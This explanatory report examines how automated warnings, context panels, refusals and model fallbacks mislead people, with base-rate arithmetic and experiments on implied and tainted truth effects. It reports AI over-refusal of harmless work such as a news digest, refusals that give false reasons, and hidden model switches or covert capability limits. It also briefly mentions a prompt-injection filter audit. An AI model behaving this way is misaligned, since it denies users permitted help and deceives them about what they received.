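# When Automated Warnings, Context Panels and Refusals Mislead People

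## What automated safety interventions are and why some will be wrong

Online platforms and AI companies handle far more posts, videos and requests than their staff could read, so they leave much of the screening to software. This software determines when a warning appears on a post, when a box of background reading appears under a video and when a chatbot declines to answer. A safety intervention is anything that a system adds, withholds or changes because content or a request scored as risky. The score comes from a classifier, a program that takes in a text, a picture or a conversation and rates how likely it is to belong to a category such as false, AI-generated or dangerous.

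Companies introduce these interventions to keep people safe or better informed, but the interventions sometimes have the opposite effect. A warning can be attached to a true story. People can also draw unintended conclusions from a correct warning or a polite refusal. The evidence on how often this happens comes from research on social media and on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

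### Four kinds of intervention

A warning label marks a particular item, explicitly or implicitly, as false, disputed, altered or AI-generated. For example, the words "altered photo" might appear under a picture of a flooded airport. YouTube has a similar feature. When someone searches for a specific claim, the site can show an outside publisher's fact check of that claim, which its software finds through a tagging system called ClaimReview.

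A context panel is a box of background information shown beside an item because of the item's topic. It does not judge the item. For example, a short reference text on the moon landing may appear under a video about it. YouTube tells users in *Topical context in information panel* that the panel appears whatever opinion the video expresses. As a result, the same box appears under videos that spread misinformation and under authoritative ones, as Science Feedback points out in *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation*.

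In a refusal, the system declines a request. Mike Loukides, who helps compile O'Reilly's monthly list of technology trends, used Anthropic's language model Claude to build a small tool that read about a dozen news sites every day and summarised the main stories. After a couple of months it stopped working, with an error message to the effect that the model's "intentionally broad safeguards" had flagged the request and could sometimes catch legitimate cybersecurity work. A digest of technology news is harmless, so this was an over-refusal.

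A fallback passes the flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. Anthropic describes how this works for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If a user asks for certain kinds of help with virology, the older Opus 5 answers instead. The reply appears under a notice that the model has switched, with a label naming the model that wrote it.

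### From score to reader

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a chatbot why making a live vaccine requires growing the virus it protects against. The question is innocent, but it shares many words with harmful ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter scores conversations in two stages. The first is a calculation on the language model's internal activity, which takes very little compute and scores every conversation while the model is writing. This stage smooths the score over neighbouring words so that one odd word does not trigger the filter. If the score passes a first threshold, a larger classifier also scores the conversation, and the final score is a weighted average of the two (0.55 for the first stage, 0.45 for the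 larger classifier). About 5.5% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to the larger classifier.

People then choose a threshold, the score above which the intervention fires. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If the threshold is 0.60 and the student's question scores 0.62, the filter fires.

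The student then receives a prewritten message, which may name a broad category such as biology but can hardly explain what in the question raised the score. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can also trigger a fallback. Something similar may have happened to Loukides, whose tool took in a dozen news sites a day.

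In the last step, the student has to guess what a short stock message means without seeing the score, the threshold or the trigger. Most of the problems described below start at this step.

No threshold eliminates the errors, because harmful and harmless requests overlap in content. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A text about that work can look much like one about making a poison. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, in which the filter fires on content or requests it was not meant to catch. Raising it does the reverse, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

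Some wrong flags are deliberate. Anthropic's classifier blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as part of what the company calls a safety margin. The company also counts "dual-use" requests, those that could serve a cure or a weapon, as proper targets. When a virologist with honest purposes makes such a request and gets the weaker model, the flag is correct by the company's definition but mistaken by hers. Any published error rate depends on which definition its publisher used.

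### Five ways to mislead

An automated intervention misleads people most plainly when it gives a wrong verdict on an item, such as labelling a genuine photograph "AI-generated" or marking a true story false. People who trust the label then believe less in something true. Researchers call this the tainted truth effect, and they also use the term when general warnings about misinformation lower belief in accurate news as well as false news.

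A context panel gives no verdict that could be wrong, but even when every sentence in it is accurate, placing it under an unrelated video can lead viewers to infer a false connection. In 2019 YouTube showed text about the September 11 attacks under live streams of the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. Axios pointed out in *YouTube's bogus Notre Dame-9/11 connection* that viewers might conclude that the broadcasters themselves linked the two events.

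Missing warnings can also mislead people. When some items carry warnings, people may assume that somebody checked the unlabelled ones and found nothing wrong with them. The implied truth effect is the resulting increase in belief in unlabelled false items. It can occur even when every label is correct, on any platform that labels only some of its false items.

A refusal can give a false impression of the topic, the user or the system's abilities, and which one depends a good deal on the reason given. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these reasons by where they place responsibility. "I can't do that" places it on the system's abilities, "my guidelines don't allow it" on the company's rules, and "that would be harmful" on the request, and so on the person who made it. The study tested 16 recent language models on 200 harmful prompts, and most of the models justified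 their refusals mainly on ethical grounds. This may be fair when the prompt is harmful. The study did not test harmless prompts, but if a filter misfires and the same wording goes out, a student with a homework question is told that the question was improper, and may conclude that the subject is more dangerous than it is. "I can't" is also untrue when the model could have answered but a rule prevented it.

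Finally, an intervention can mislead people by being hidden, as when a system switches to a fallback model or changes an answer without telling the user. The user then believes the answer is the best work of the model they chose, when it came from a weaker model or from the same model with its abilities deliberately limited. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had limited a model in this way and reversed course soon after its release.

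Of these problems, only a wrong verdict requires the classifier to make a mistake. People can still mistake a panel on the correct topic for a verdict on the video, and a refusal of a dangerous request can still give a false reason. A hidden intervention deceives everyone it affects, even if it is applied only in the right cases. Better classifiers would therefore reduce only some of these problems.

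### False beliefs and lost trust

If a chatbot refuses to answer a question about the side effects of a common medicine, one person might wrongly conclude that the medicine is dangerous. Another might decide that the chatbot is useless and look the answer up elsewhere. That person believes nothing new about the medicine but trusts the chatbot less.

These outcomes need different measurements. To measure an effect on belief, researchers ask people who saw the intervention and people who didn't to rate how accurate various items are, then compare how well each group's ratings match the facts. A common summary measure is discernment, the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. To measure trust, researchers ask people whether the system is reliable and whether they would use it again, or track whether they keep using it.

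*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people's satisfaction with AI responses can differ from their judgments of accuracy. Its 599 participants each judged 18 responses, a mix of correct answers, made-up answers and, in most groups, refusals. People noticed some difference between the answers, rating the made-up ones as less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A researcher with only the satisfaction scores would have ranked a false answer above an honest "I am unable to answer". The refusals expressed uncertainty, not safety concerns, so the result is useful for deciding what to measure but much less so for predicting how people react to a safety filter.

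A bad reaction to an intervention does not show that the intervention was a mistake. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found in a user study that every style of refusal drew negative reactions, though partial answers drew the mildest. Users with malicious aims who met a justified refusal reacted more negatively than users with harmless aims who met an unjustified one. A loss of trust can even make people's beliefs more accurate, as when a user stops taking a filter's flags seriously because most of them are wrong.

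### How a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Simple arithmetic shows whether most of a filter's flags are wrong, and the result surprises many people. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A filter with these rates would look respectable in a test.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
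|---|---|---|---|
| Filter fires | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Filter does not fire | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table and use it to calculate three quantities. The base rate is the share of screened sessions that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions on which the filter fires, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%, which means that more than 99 of every 100 people the filter stops have done nothing wrong.

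In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful cases that the filter catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The top of the fraction is the share of all sessions that are correctly flagged. The bottom is the share that are flagged at all, correctly or wrongly. With the numbers above, correct flags make up 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 of all sessions and wrong flags make up 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999, about a hundred times as many. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless sessions is far more than 95% of the harmful ones.

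Cutting the false-positive rate improves precision far more than catching more of the harmful sessions does. A filter that caught all 100 harmful sessions at the same false-positive rate would still have a precision just under 1%. If that rate fell to 0.05%, the filter would wrongly flag about 500 sessions, and precision would rise to 95 out of 595, or about 16%. For half of the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 10,500.

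A filter's precision also changes with the mix of traffic, even if the filter stays the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical defence against impersonation in voice and video calls. It stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through. If one interaction in a hundred is an attack, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are correct. That falls to 8.3% at one in a thousand and 0.9% at one in ten thousand. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a detector ranks bad cases above good ones, would be the same in all three situations.

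A precision figure without a base rate is a poor guide to how a filter will perform elsewhere. Since base rates are rarely known exactly, Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a plausible range of them. They also caution that a false-positive rate measured on deliberately difficult harmless cases may be higher than the rate on ordinary traffic, which would make precision calculated from it too low.

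A wrong flag could have misled any of the 9,999 people in the table. How many were actually misled depends on the message and how they interpreted it, which only experiments can determine.

### "Fires in 1% of sessions" and "is wrong 1% of the time"

The filter in the table fires in 1.01% of sessions, and 99% of its firings are wrong. A second filter, run on another million sessions of which 10,000 are harmful, could fire in exactly those 10,000. It would then fire in 1% of sessions and never be wrong. The two firing rates are nearly the same, so they can't be used to tell which filter is usually wrong.

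Where nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the firing rate, because the wrong flags cannot outnumber all the flags. This is probably why people so easily confuse the two. But the firing rate does not determine precision, the share of flags that are correct, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to believe a flag.

The confusion turns up in companies' own publications. Cunningham and colleagues give a "flag rate" of 0.05% for their filter and define it as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work for general readers, describes the figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If almost every query is harmless, the two rates are nearly equal, but they measure different things. Readers of the summary could easily think that one in every 2,000 refusals is a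 mistake, when the figure is compatible with nearly all refusals being mistakes, or very few.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It did not say how often that happened. The average can also hide large differences between users, such as a biologist and a novelist. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

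Most published figures are firing rates because a company can easily get them by counting entries in its logs. To estimate precision, someone has to judge a sample of flagged sessions. To estimate how many harmful sessions the filter missed, someone has to review unflagged sessions too, and in the example above, a random sample of 10,000 of those would contain only 0.05 harmful sessions on average. Judging sessions is also hard because the harm often lies in a purpose that the text doesn't reveal, and Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), who built a filter for customer-facing AI systems at Uber, warn that the rates at which their filter allows and blocks requests are not estimates of its errors, and that estimating those would require labelled or independently judged samples.

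Studies occasionally report actual false-positive rates, but these need to be read with some care. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had Claude assess the safety of its own conversations and reports a false-positive rate of 1%, measured against the flags of a stronger classifier. The figure therefore measures disagreement between two automated systems, so an innocent conversation that both flag does not count as an error.

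Measuring how often an intervention wrongly fires requires defining what counts as firing. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a filter against malicious instructions hidden in the material that AI systems read. In the same test run, the false-positive rate was 11.70% if sending a case to a human reviewer counted as an intervention and 1.51% if it did not. Fallbacks raise the same difficulty because the user gets an answer, but from another model. When testing Fable 5, Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's replies in Fable 5's score, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

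## Experiments on correct labels and their side effects

If a platform marks only false headlines as false, people who see the marks should believe those headlines less, and experiments show that they generally do. The effect on belief in other headlines is harder to predict. The implied truth effect would make unmarked false headlines more believable, and the tainted truth effect would make true ones less believable.

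### Why a missing label can be evidence

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the effect and explained it with a simple model. A headline without a warning is ambiguous because fact-checkers may have passed it or may never have looked at it. In the model, a reader starts with estimates of how likely the headline is to be true, how likely checkers are to have examined it, and how often checkers get it wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives what the reader should believe after seeing a warning or seeing none.

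Take a reader who looks at 100 headlines and expects half of them to be true. She thinks that checkers examine 40 of them, picked without regard to whether they are true, and misjudge one in ten. She therefore expects the following:

- Of the 20 true headlines that get checked, 18 pass and 2 wrongly receive a warning.
- Of the 20 false headlines that get checked, 18 receive a warning and 2 wrongly pass.
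- The other 60 headlines, half of them true, go unchecked.

That leaves 80 headlines without a warning, of which 48 are true. When she sees no warning, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 60%. In symbols, if *p* is her starting estimate, *q* the chance of a check and *e* the chance of an error,

P(true, given no warning) = *p*(1 − *qe*) / [*p*(1 − *qe*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*(1 − *e*))]

With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.1, this is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60. The estimate rises whenever the reader starts out uncertain and thinks there is some chance of a check, as long as checkers are right more often than wrong. The rise is small if she thinks checks are rare. At *q* = 0.05, her estimate goes from 50% to 51%.

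Under the model, a possible remedy is for the platform to also label headlines that pass fact-checking as "true". A missing label can then only mean that nobody checked the headline, so it gives the reader no reason to change her mind about it.

| What the reader sees | Warnings only | Warnings and "true" marks |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | 10% likely to be true | 10% |
| A "true" mark | – | 90% |
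| No label | 60% | 50% |

The reader's reasoning is rational. If she is right about how much the platform checks, unlabelled headlines are true more often. She believes the unlabelled false headlines more, but the warnings lower her belief in the labelled ones by a larger total, so her average belief in the 50 false headlines falls from 50% to 42%.

Suppose instead that checkers examine only 5 headlines in 100, but she still believes they examine 40. Only about 2 of the 50 false headlines carry a warning, and she gives the other 48 a 60% chance of being true. Her average belief in false headlines rises to about 58%. In this model, then, correct warnings make people more misinformed overall only if people overestimate how much the platform checks.

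### The experiments behind the effect

Pennycook and colleagues tested the model in the summer of 2017 on 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant rated the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. One group saw no labels. In the other group, 6 of the 12 false headlines carried the label Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

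In the group without labels, false headlines got a mean accuracy score of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who saw warnings on some headlines, false headlines scored 0.187 with a warning and 0.229 without one. Unlabelled true headlines also scored higher in this group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. The drop for labelled headlines and the rise for unlabelled ones were both statistically significant but very small, and the rise was about a third the size of the drop. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many people overlooked the rather subtle label or didn't understand it.

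Scores rose about equally for unlabelled true and unlabelled false headlines, so people could tell these apart as well as before. Across all 24 headlines, the gap between the scores of true and false ones widened slightly, from 0.310 to about 0.334. The warnings therefore improved discernment a little, even though they also made some false headlines more believable.

The second experiment, in February 2019, asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing headlines on social media. This time the warning was hard to miss, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw this stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

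| | No labels | "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The warning nearly halved people's willingness to share the false headlines that carried it, but raised their willingness to share the other false headlines by 6.4 percentage points. Adding the "TRUE" stamps eliminated this side effect and even slightly reversed it (second row).

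The remedy also reduced sharing of true headlines that had no stamp, from 40.9% with no labels at all to 35.2%. On a real platform, most accurate stories would be unstamped because fact-checkers would not have reached them. In the experiment, where most headlines carried a stamp, labels still widened the average gap between sharing of true and false headlines, from about 11 percentage points without labels to 23 with warnings and 26 with both stamps.

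Participants' explanations fit the model fairly well. Among those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought someone had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% of those who saw both stamps. In the first experiment, 21.5% of the people asked thought so.

Participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps had good reason to take a missing stamp as evidence that a headline was true. Pennycook and colleagues had told everyone in the second experiment that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75% of the headlines, and 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines each person in this group saw were true. On a large platform, most false posts never reach a fact-checker, so a missing label is very weak evidence that a post is true. The experiment shows that people draw the inference when it is justified, but not how strongly they draw it on a platform that checks few posts, where it would do harm.

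### Attempts to find the effect again

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment from May 2017. Participants recruited through the same website saw nine political headlines, six of them false. In some groups, four of the six false headlines carried a tag, either "Disputed" or "Rated false". The tags reduced the share of false-headline ratings that were "somewhat accurate" or "very accurate" from 29% to 19% with "Disputed" and 16% with "Rated false". The blunter wording therefore worked somewhat better.

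Clayton and colleagues found no statistically significant change in belief in the untagged false headlines. Their experiment was too small to detect an effect of the size Pennycook and colleagues found, so it isn't the failed replication it is sometimes taken to be. On a four-point scale, belief in untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 when others were tagged "Disputed" and by 0.04 when others were tagged "Rated false", compared with 0.03 in Pennycook and colleagues' study. The margins of error ran from −0.07 to 0.11 for one tag and from −0.05 to 0.16 for the other, so the result is compatible with no implied truth effect and with one several times larger than the original.

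Altay and Gilardi (2024) put "AI-generated" labels on some news headlines and found no change in people's belief in the unlabelled ones. But Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labelled some images the same way and found that people became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that pictures may affect people differently from text.

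The implied truth effect is probably real, at least when labels are frequent and easy to see, but its size on a working platform is unknown. Pennycook and colleagues had survey participants judge headlines one after another, and they note that Facebook made it very hard for outside researchers to run such studies on the site.

### Warnings that make people doubt true news

Clayton and colleagues tested a general warning modelled on the tips for spotting false news that Facebook put at the top of people's feeds in 2017 and 2018. Without any tags on individual headlines, the warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 on the four-point scale and belief in true headlines by 0.12. The difference between those two figures could be chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped people tell true headlines from false ones. The tags on individual headlines lowered belief in false headlines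 more and did not reduce belief in true ones.

Clayton and colleagues offer the tainted truth effect, an idea from eyewitness research, as one possible explanation. Witnesses who are told that they may have received misleading information tend to overcorrect and then recognise fewer of the things that really happened. Another explanation is that talk of false news reminds people that it exists, so they trust whatever they read next a little less.

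The two side effects may also cancel each other out. When people in the experiment saw the general message together with "Rated false" tags, the message no longer lowered their belief in true headlines. Perhaps the tags focused their suspicion on specific headlines and made the others look safer, but Clayton and colleagues did not design the study to test this.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) looked for the same problem in a wider set of interventions. They ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in the treatment groups each saw two Facebook posts that contained fact checks, media literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation. Everyone then rated a series of true and false claims. None of the posts was a warning label on an item, so the results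 are more relevant to general warnings than to labels.

In the United States, fact checks that named the politician or outlet behind a false claim lowered the average rating of false claims by 0.35 and of true claims by 0.11. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered the ratings of false claims by 0.14 and of true claims by 0.13, so people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. The results in Poland were broadly similar. In Hong Kong none of the effects was statistically significant, possibly because the participants were younger.

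Only the fact checks in the United States clearly improved discernment. In Poland no intervention improved it, and the news coverage made it worse. Hoes and colleagues also wrote alternative versions of each intervention that they hoped would avoid the side effect, such as tips on spotting bias instead of fake news. These did no better, though more than a third of participants failed a test of whether they had noticed what their posts emphasised.

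Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true claims matters, because most people come across far more reliable news than misinformation. If wrongly doubting a true claim is as bad as wrongly believing a false one, a rough calculation from the American figures suggests that fact checks naming the source do more harm than good for anyone who sees more than about three true claims for every false one (0.35 divided by 0.11). For the news coverage, the threshold is roughly one to one. Most readers would be well above both thresholds.

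There are reasons not to take this calculation too literally. Doubting a true report about a local budget does less damage than believing a false one about a vaccine. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had also disappeared. Most of the interventions didn't change people's trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. A single exposure seems to do no lasting harm, though a person who sees such messages every day might be continually affected.

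### The case for labels

In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) found that warnings reduced both belief in the labelled posts and willingness to share them, on average and also among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. They first developed a measure of trust in fact-checkers with 1,000 people. They then pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts, either without labels or with warnings on many of the false ones. The results are the best evidence against many critics' worry that people who distrust fact-checkers will ignore a warning or even believe the item more out of defiance.

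The British Psychological Society reports two possible reasons. Someone who is sceptical of fact-checkers in general may still believe a particular warning. People may also fear for their reputation if they share something visibly marked as false, whether or not they believe the warning.

Other experiments also indicate that defiance is rare. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the warning was about twice as effective on headlines that suited the participant's politics as on those that didn't. Clayton and colleagues found that "Disputed" tags worked about equally well on supporters and opponents of Donald Trump.

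A possible exception is *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024), which tested "disputed" tags on Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. According to PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters*, the tags could increase belief among Trump voters, while Biden voters hardly reacted. The participants came from an online platform and the claims were highly politically charged, so the result may not apply to other topics. It does suggest that claims people have already made up their minds about are harder to correct than the unfamiliar headlines used in most experiments. Clayton and colleagues had raised the same possibility about their own results.

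Martel and Rand's findings largely answer the worry about defiance, but they don't settle the question of side effects. The main result concerns the posts that carried a label, and the experiments put warnings on a high proportion of the false posts, so few unlabelled false posts could gain credibility from lacking one. A label could reduce belief in the item it is attached to, among nearly everyone, and still slightly increase belief in the items around it.

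### When the side effects could outweigh the benefit

Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings would make false headlines more believed and more widely shared on average if fewer than a third of them carried one. The calculation balances two quantities. If *t* is the share of false headlines with a warning, *w* the drop in belief or sharing that a warning causes and *i* the rise for unlabelled false headlines, the two cancel when

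*t* × *w* = (1 − *t*) × *i*, or *t* = *i* / (*w* + *i*)

In the sharing experiment, *w* was 13.7 percentage points and *i* was 6.4, so the break-even point was 32%. With the first experiment's estimates for belief (*w* = 0.032, *i* = 0.011), it was about 26%.

Few platforms could label a quarter of the false posts they carry, because checking a claim takes much longer than inventing one. Labels also arrive late. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers disputed it. Meanwhile, the story circulated without a warning alongside others that had one.

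Even so, the break-even figure does not show that labels on real platforms do more harm than good. It assumes that *i* stays the same as labels become rarer, whereas in the model *i* shrinks as readers come to think less checking is being done. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge this. Their experiments labelled half or three-quarters of the false headlines, far above the break-even point, so the results do not show how people react when one false post in fifty carries a label. The side effect would outweigh the benefit only if people kept assuming that unlabelled posts had passed a check, even though they hardly ever saw a label.

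The figure also counts only false headlines. Someone who trusts all unlabelled posts a little more will also believe more true posts, which are the majority on most feeds. Labels improved discernment in both experiments. People who mainly want to stop dangerous falsehoods from spreading, rather than to keep the public well informed overall, will care more about the unlabelled false headlines than about discernment.

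The balance of benefit and harm is worse for general warnings, because they lower belief in true and false items by similar amounts and true items are far more common. To be worthwhile, such a warning would need to target places where false items are unusually common, or people about to make a decision in which believing a falsehood would be very harmful.

*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand in which people saw false headlines, some marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", and later saw them again without labels. Having seen a headline before made it seem more accurate, even if it had carried the warning. A label may therefore lose much of its effect if the platform removes it or users see the same claim elsewhere without it.

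### "AI-generated" as a verdict

Platforms are now adding labels about how an item was made, in addition to the labels discussed so far, which are about whether it is true. They are doing so partly because the law increasingly requires it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose certain AI-generated media, and California passed a similar law in September 2024. An "AI-generated" label on a picture of a flood is correct if a model made the picture, whether or not the flood happened.

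Many people treat an "AI-generated" label as a judgment on the claim itself. Altay and Gilardi found that people believed headlines with this label less and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. According to *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), the explanation given for this result is that people assumed AI had made up the entire story. The same assumption would hurt someone who had only used a language model to tidy up the wording of an accurate headline.

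Not every study finds such an effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labelling a text as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. According to the paper, earlier results were mixed, and most came from people who had volunteered for online panels. The study therefore used a probability sample of British adults, in which researchers select participants at random from the population. Half of them saw the text with the label, and half saw it without.

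#### What the wording changes

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels that describe how content was made, such as "generated using artificial intelligence", from labels that warn of harm, such as "could mislead people". They tested both kinds on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. After an unrelated task to distract them, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

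Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. An effect of 0.14 is small. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would be more sceptical than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

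The "AI-Generated" label thus had more than half the effect of "False", although it does not indicate whether a claim is true. For these images that was a good outcome, and a reasonable one, because a photograph is evidence that something happened, and people lose that evidence when they learn that a computer made the image.

The second experiment combined the two kinds of wording. A label that described the image as AI-generated and also warned that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. This was the largest effect on belief among the combinations, but the experiment found no sign that either part strengthened the other. Wording also affected whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, and labels that only identified an image as AI-generated had little influence.

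A platform that wants to tell people where an image came from without judging it would therefore do best with a plain "AI-generated" label, but even this wording lowers belief. Every image in the two experiments was misleading, so the experiments can't show how the label affects accurate posts.

#### Accurate posts and ordinary photographs

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their study to fill this gap. Their 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the European Union, each judged 24 social media posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image, and the four combinations were equally common. One group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In another group, a third of the posts were labelled wrongly. For each post, participants were asked whether they believed the claim and answered yes or no.

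The researchers considered three possible effects of labels. Labels might make people think harder about every post, or only about the labelled ones, and either way people would judge more posts correctly. Or people might simply take a label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true".

The third possibility fitted best. Compared with people who saw no labels, those in the two groups with labels judged posts as follows:

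| Claim and image | Effect of labels on correct judgments | Approximate change in the odds of a correct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More often correct | Up by a quarter |
| True claim, AI image | Less often correct | Down by a fifth |
| False claim, human-made image | Less often correct | Down by a seventh |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear difference | – |

The figures in the last column are rough because they are calculated from the study's rounded regression coefficients, but they show that the side effects were about as large as the benefit. All the effects were modest in absolute terms. For example, people recognised a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

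The drop for true claims with AI images is a tainted truth effect caused by a correct label. Some loss of confidence is sensible, since a synthetic picture is not evidence for a claim, but participants often rejected the claim itself. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may dislike AI-generated content or see no good reason to illustrate real news with it. The researchers expected little immediate damage to journalism because few news agencies were using realistic AI images.

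The drop for false claims with human-made images may be more serious. Old photographs with a new, false caption are a common form of misinformation, and AI labels don't apply to them. If people take the missing label as a sign that the claim is sound, even a perfectly accurate AI-labelling system makes these posts more convincing. The study can't show whether people reasoned this way. The labels may instead have drawn their attention to the dangers of AI and away from older kinds of deception.

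Höltervennhoff and colleagues also measured how well people separated true claims from false ones overall, using a statistic called *d′* ("d-prime"). It compares how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The average *d′* was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges, but better evidence that labels don't help much.

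The wrong labels probably don't explain this result, even though the comparison pools people who saw only correct labels with people who saw some wrong ones. For AI images, the tendency to read a label as "false" was stronger among people whose labels were all correct, while the two groups did not clearly differ for human-made images.

The mix of posts matters here, as it did for fact-checking labels. The study used equal numbers of all four kinds. On a platform where most AI images accompany false claims, readers who take the label to mean that the claim is false will usually be right. As more people use AI to illustrate accurate posts, that assumption will mislead readers more often, even if every label remains correct.

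About 76% of participants still wanted to see the labels on real platforms, and 58% thought the labels had influenced their judgments at least a little. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain what an AI label does and does not mean, and that they also look for ways to certify authentic content. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in the description of some videos whose origin it can confirm. Like the "TRUE" stamps that Pennycook and colleagues tried, this label could make genuine videos without it look suspicious.

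## Experiments on labels that are wrong

A wrong label does direct harm if people believe it. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) tested whether people believe wrong labels in three experiments with 1,313 participants. They put warning labels, some of them wrong, on news headlines and compared separate groups of people. Participants relied on the labels when deciding which news to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Accurate headlines therefore lost trust, which is called the tainted truth effect.

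Labels about how an item was made have the same effect. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, humans had written some of the headlines labelled "AI-generated". According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, participants doubted these as much as the headlines AI had written. Very few of those surveyed thought they could tell the two apart by eye, so they had no obvious way to notice the mistake.

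### Do people follow labels because labels are usually right?

Horne and Nevo argue that people have learned to follow labels. Until recently, humans wrote most warning labels and got most of them right, so "distrust whatever has a warning" was a quick rule that usually worked. Psychologists call such a rule ecologically rational, meaning it suits the environment in which people learned it. The rule can mislead people when they apply it where labels are wrong more often.

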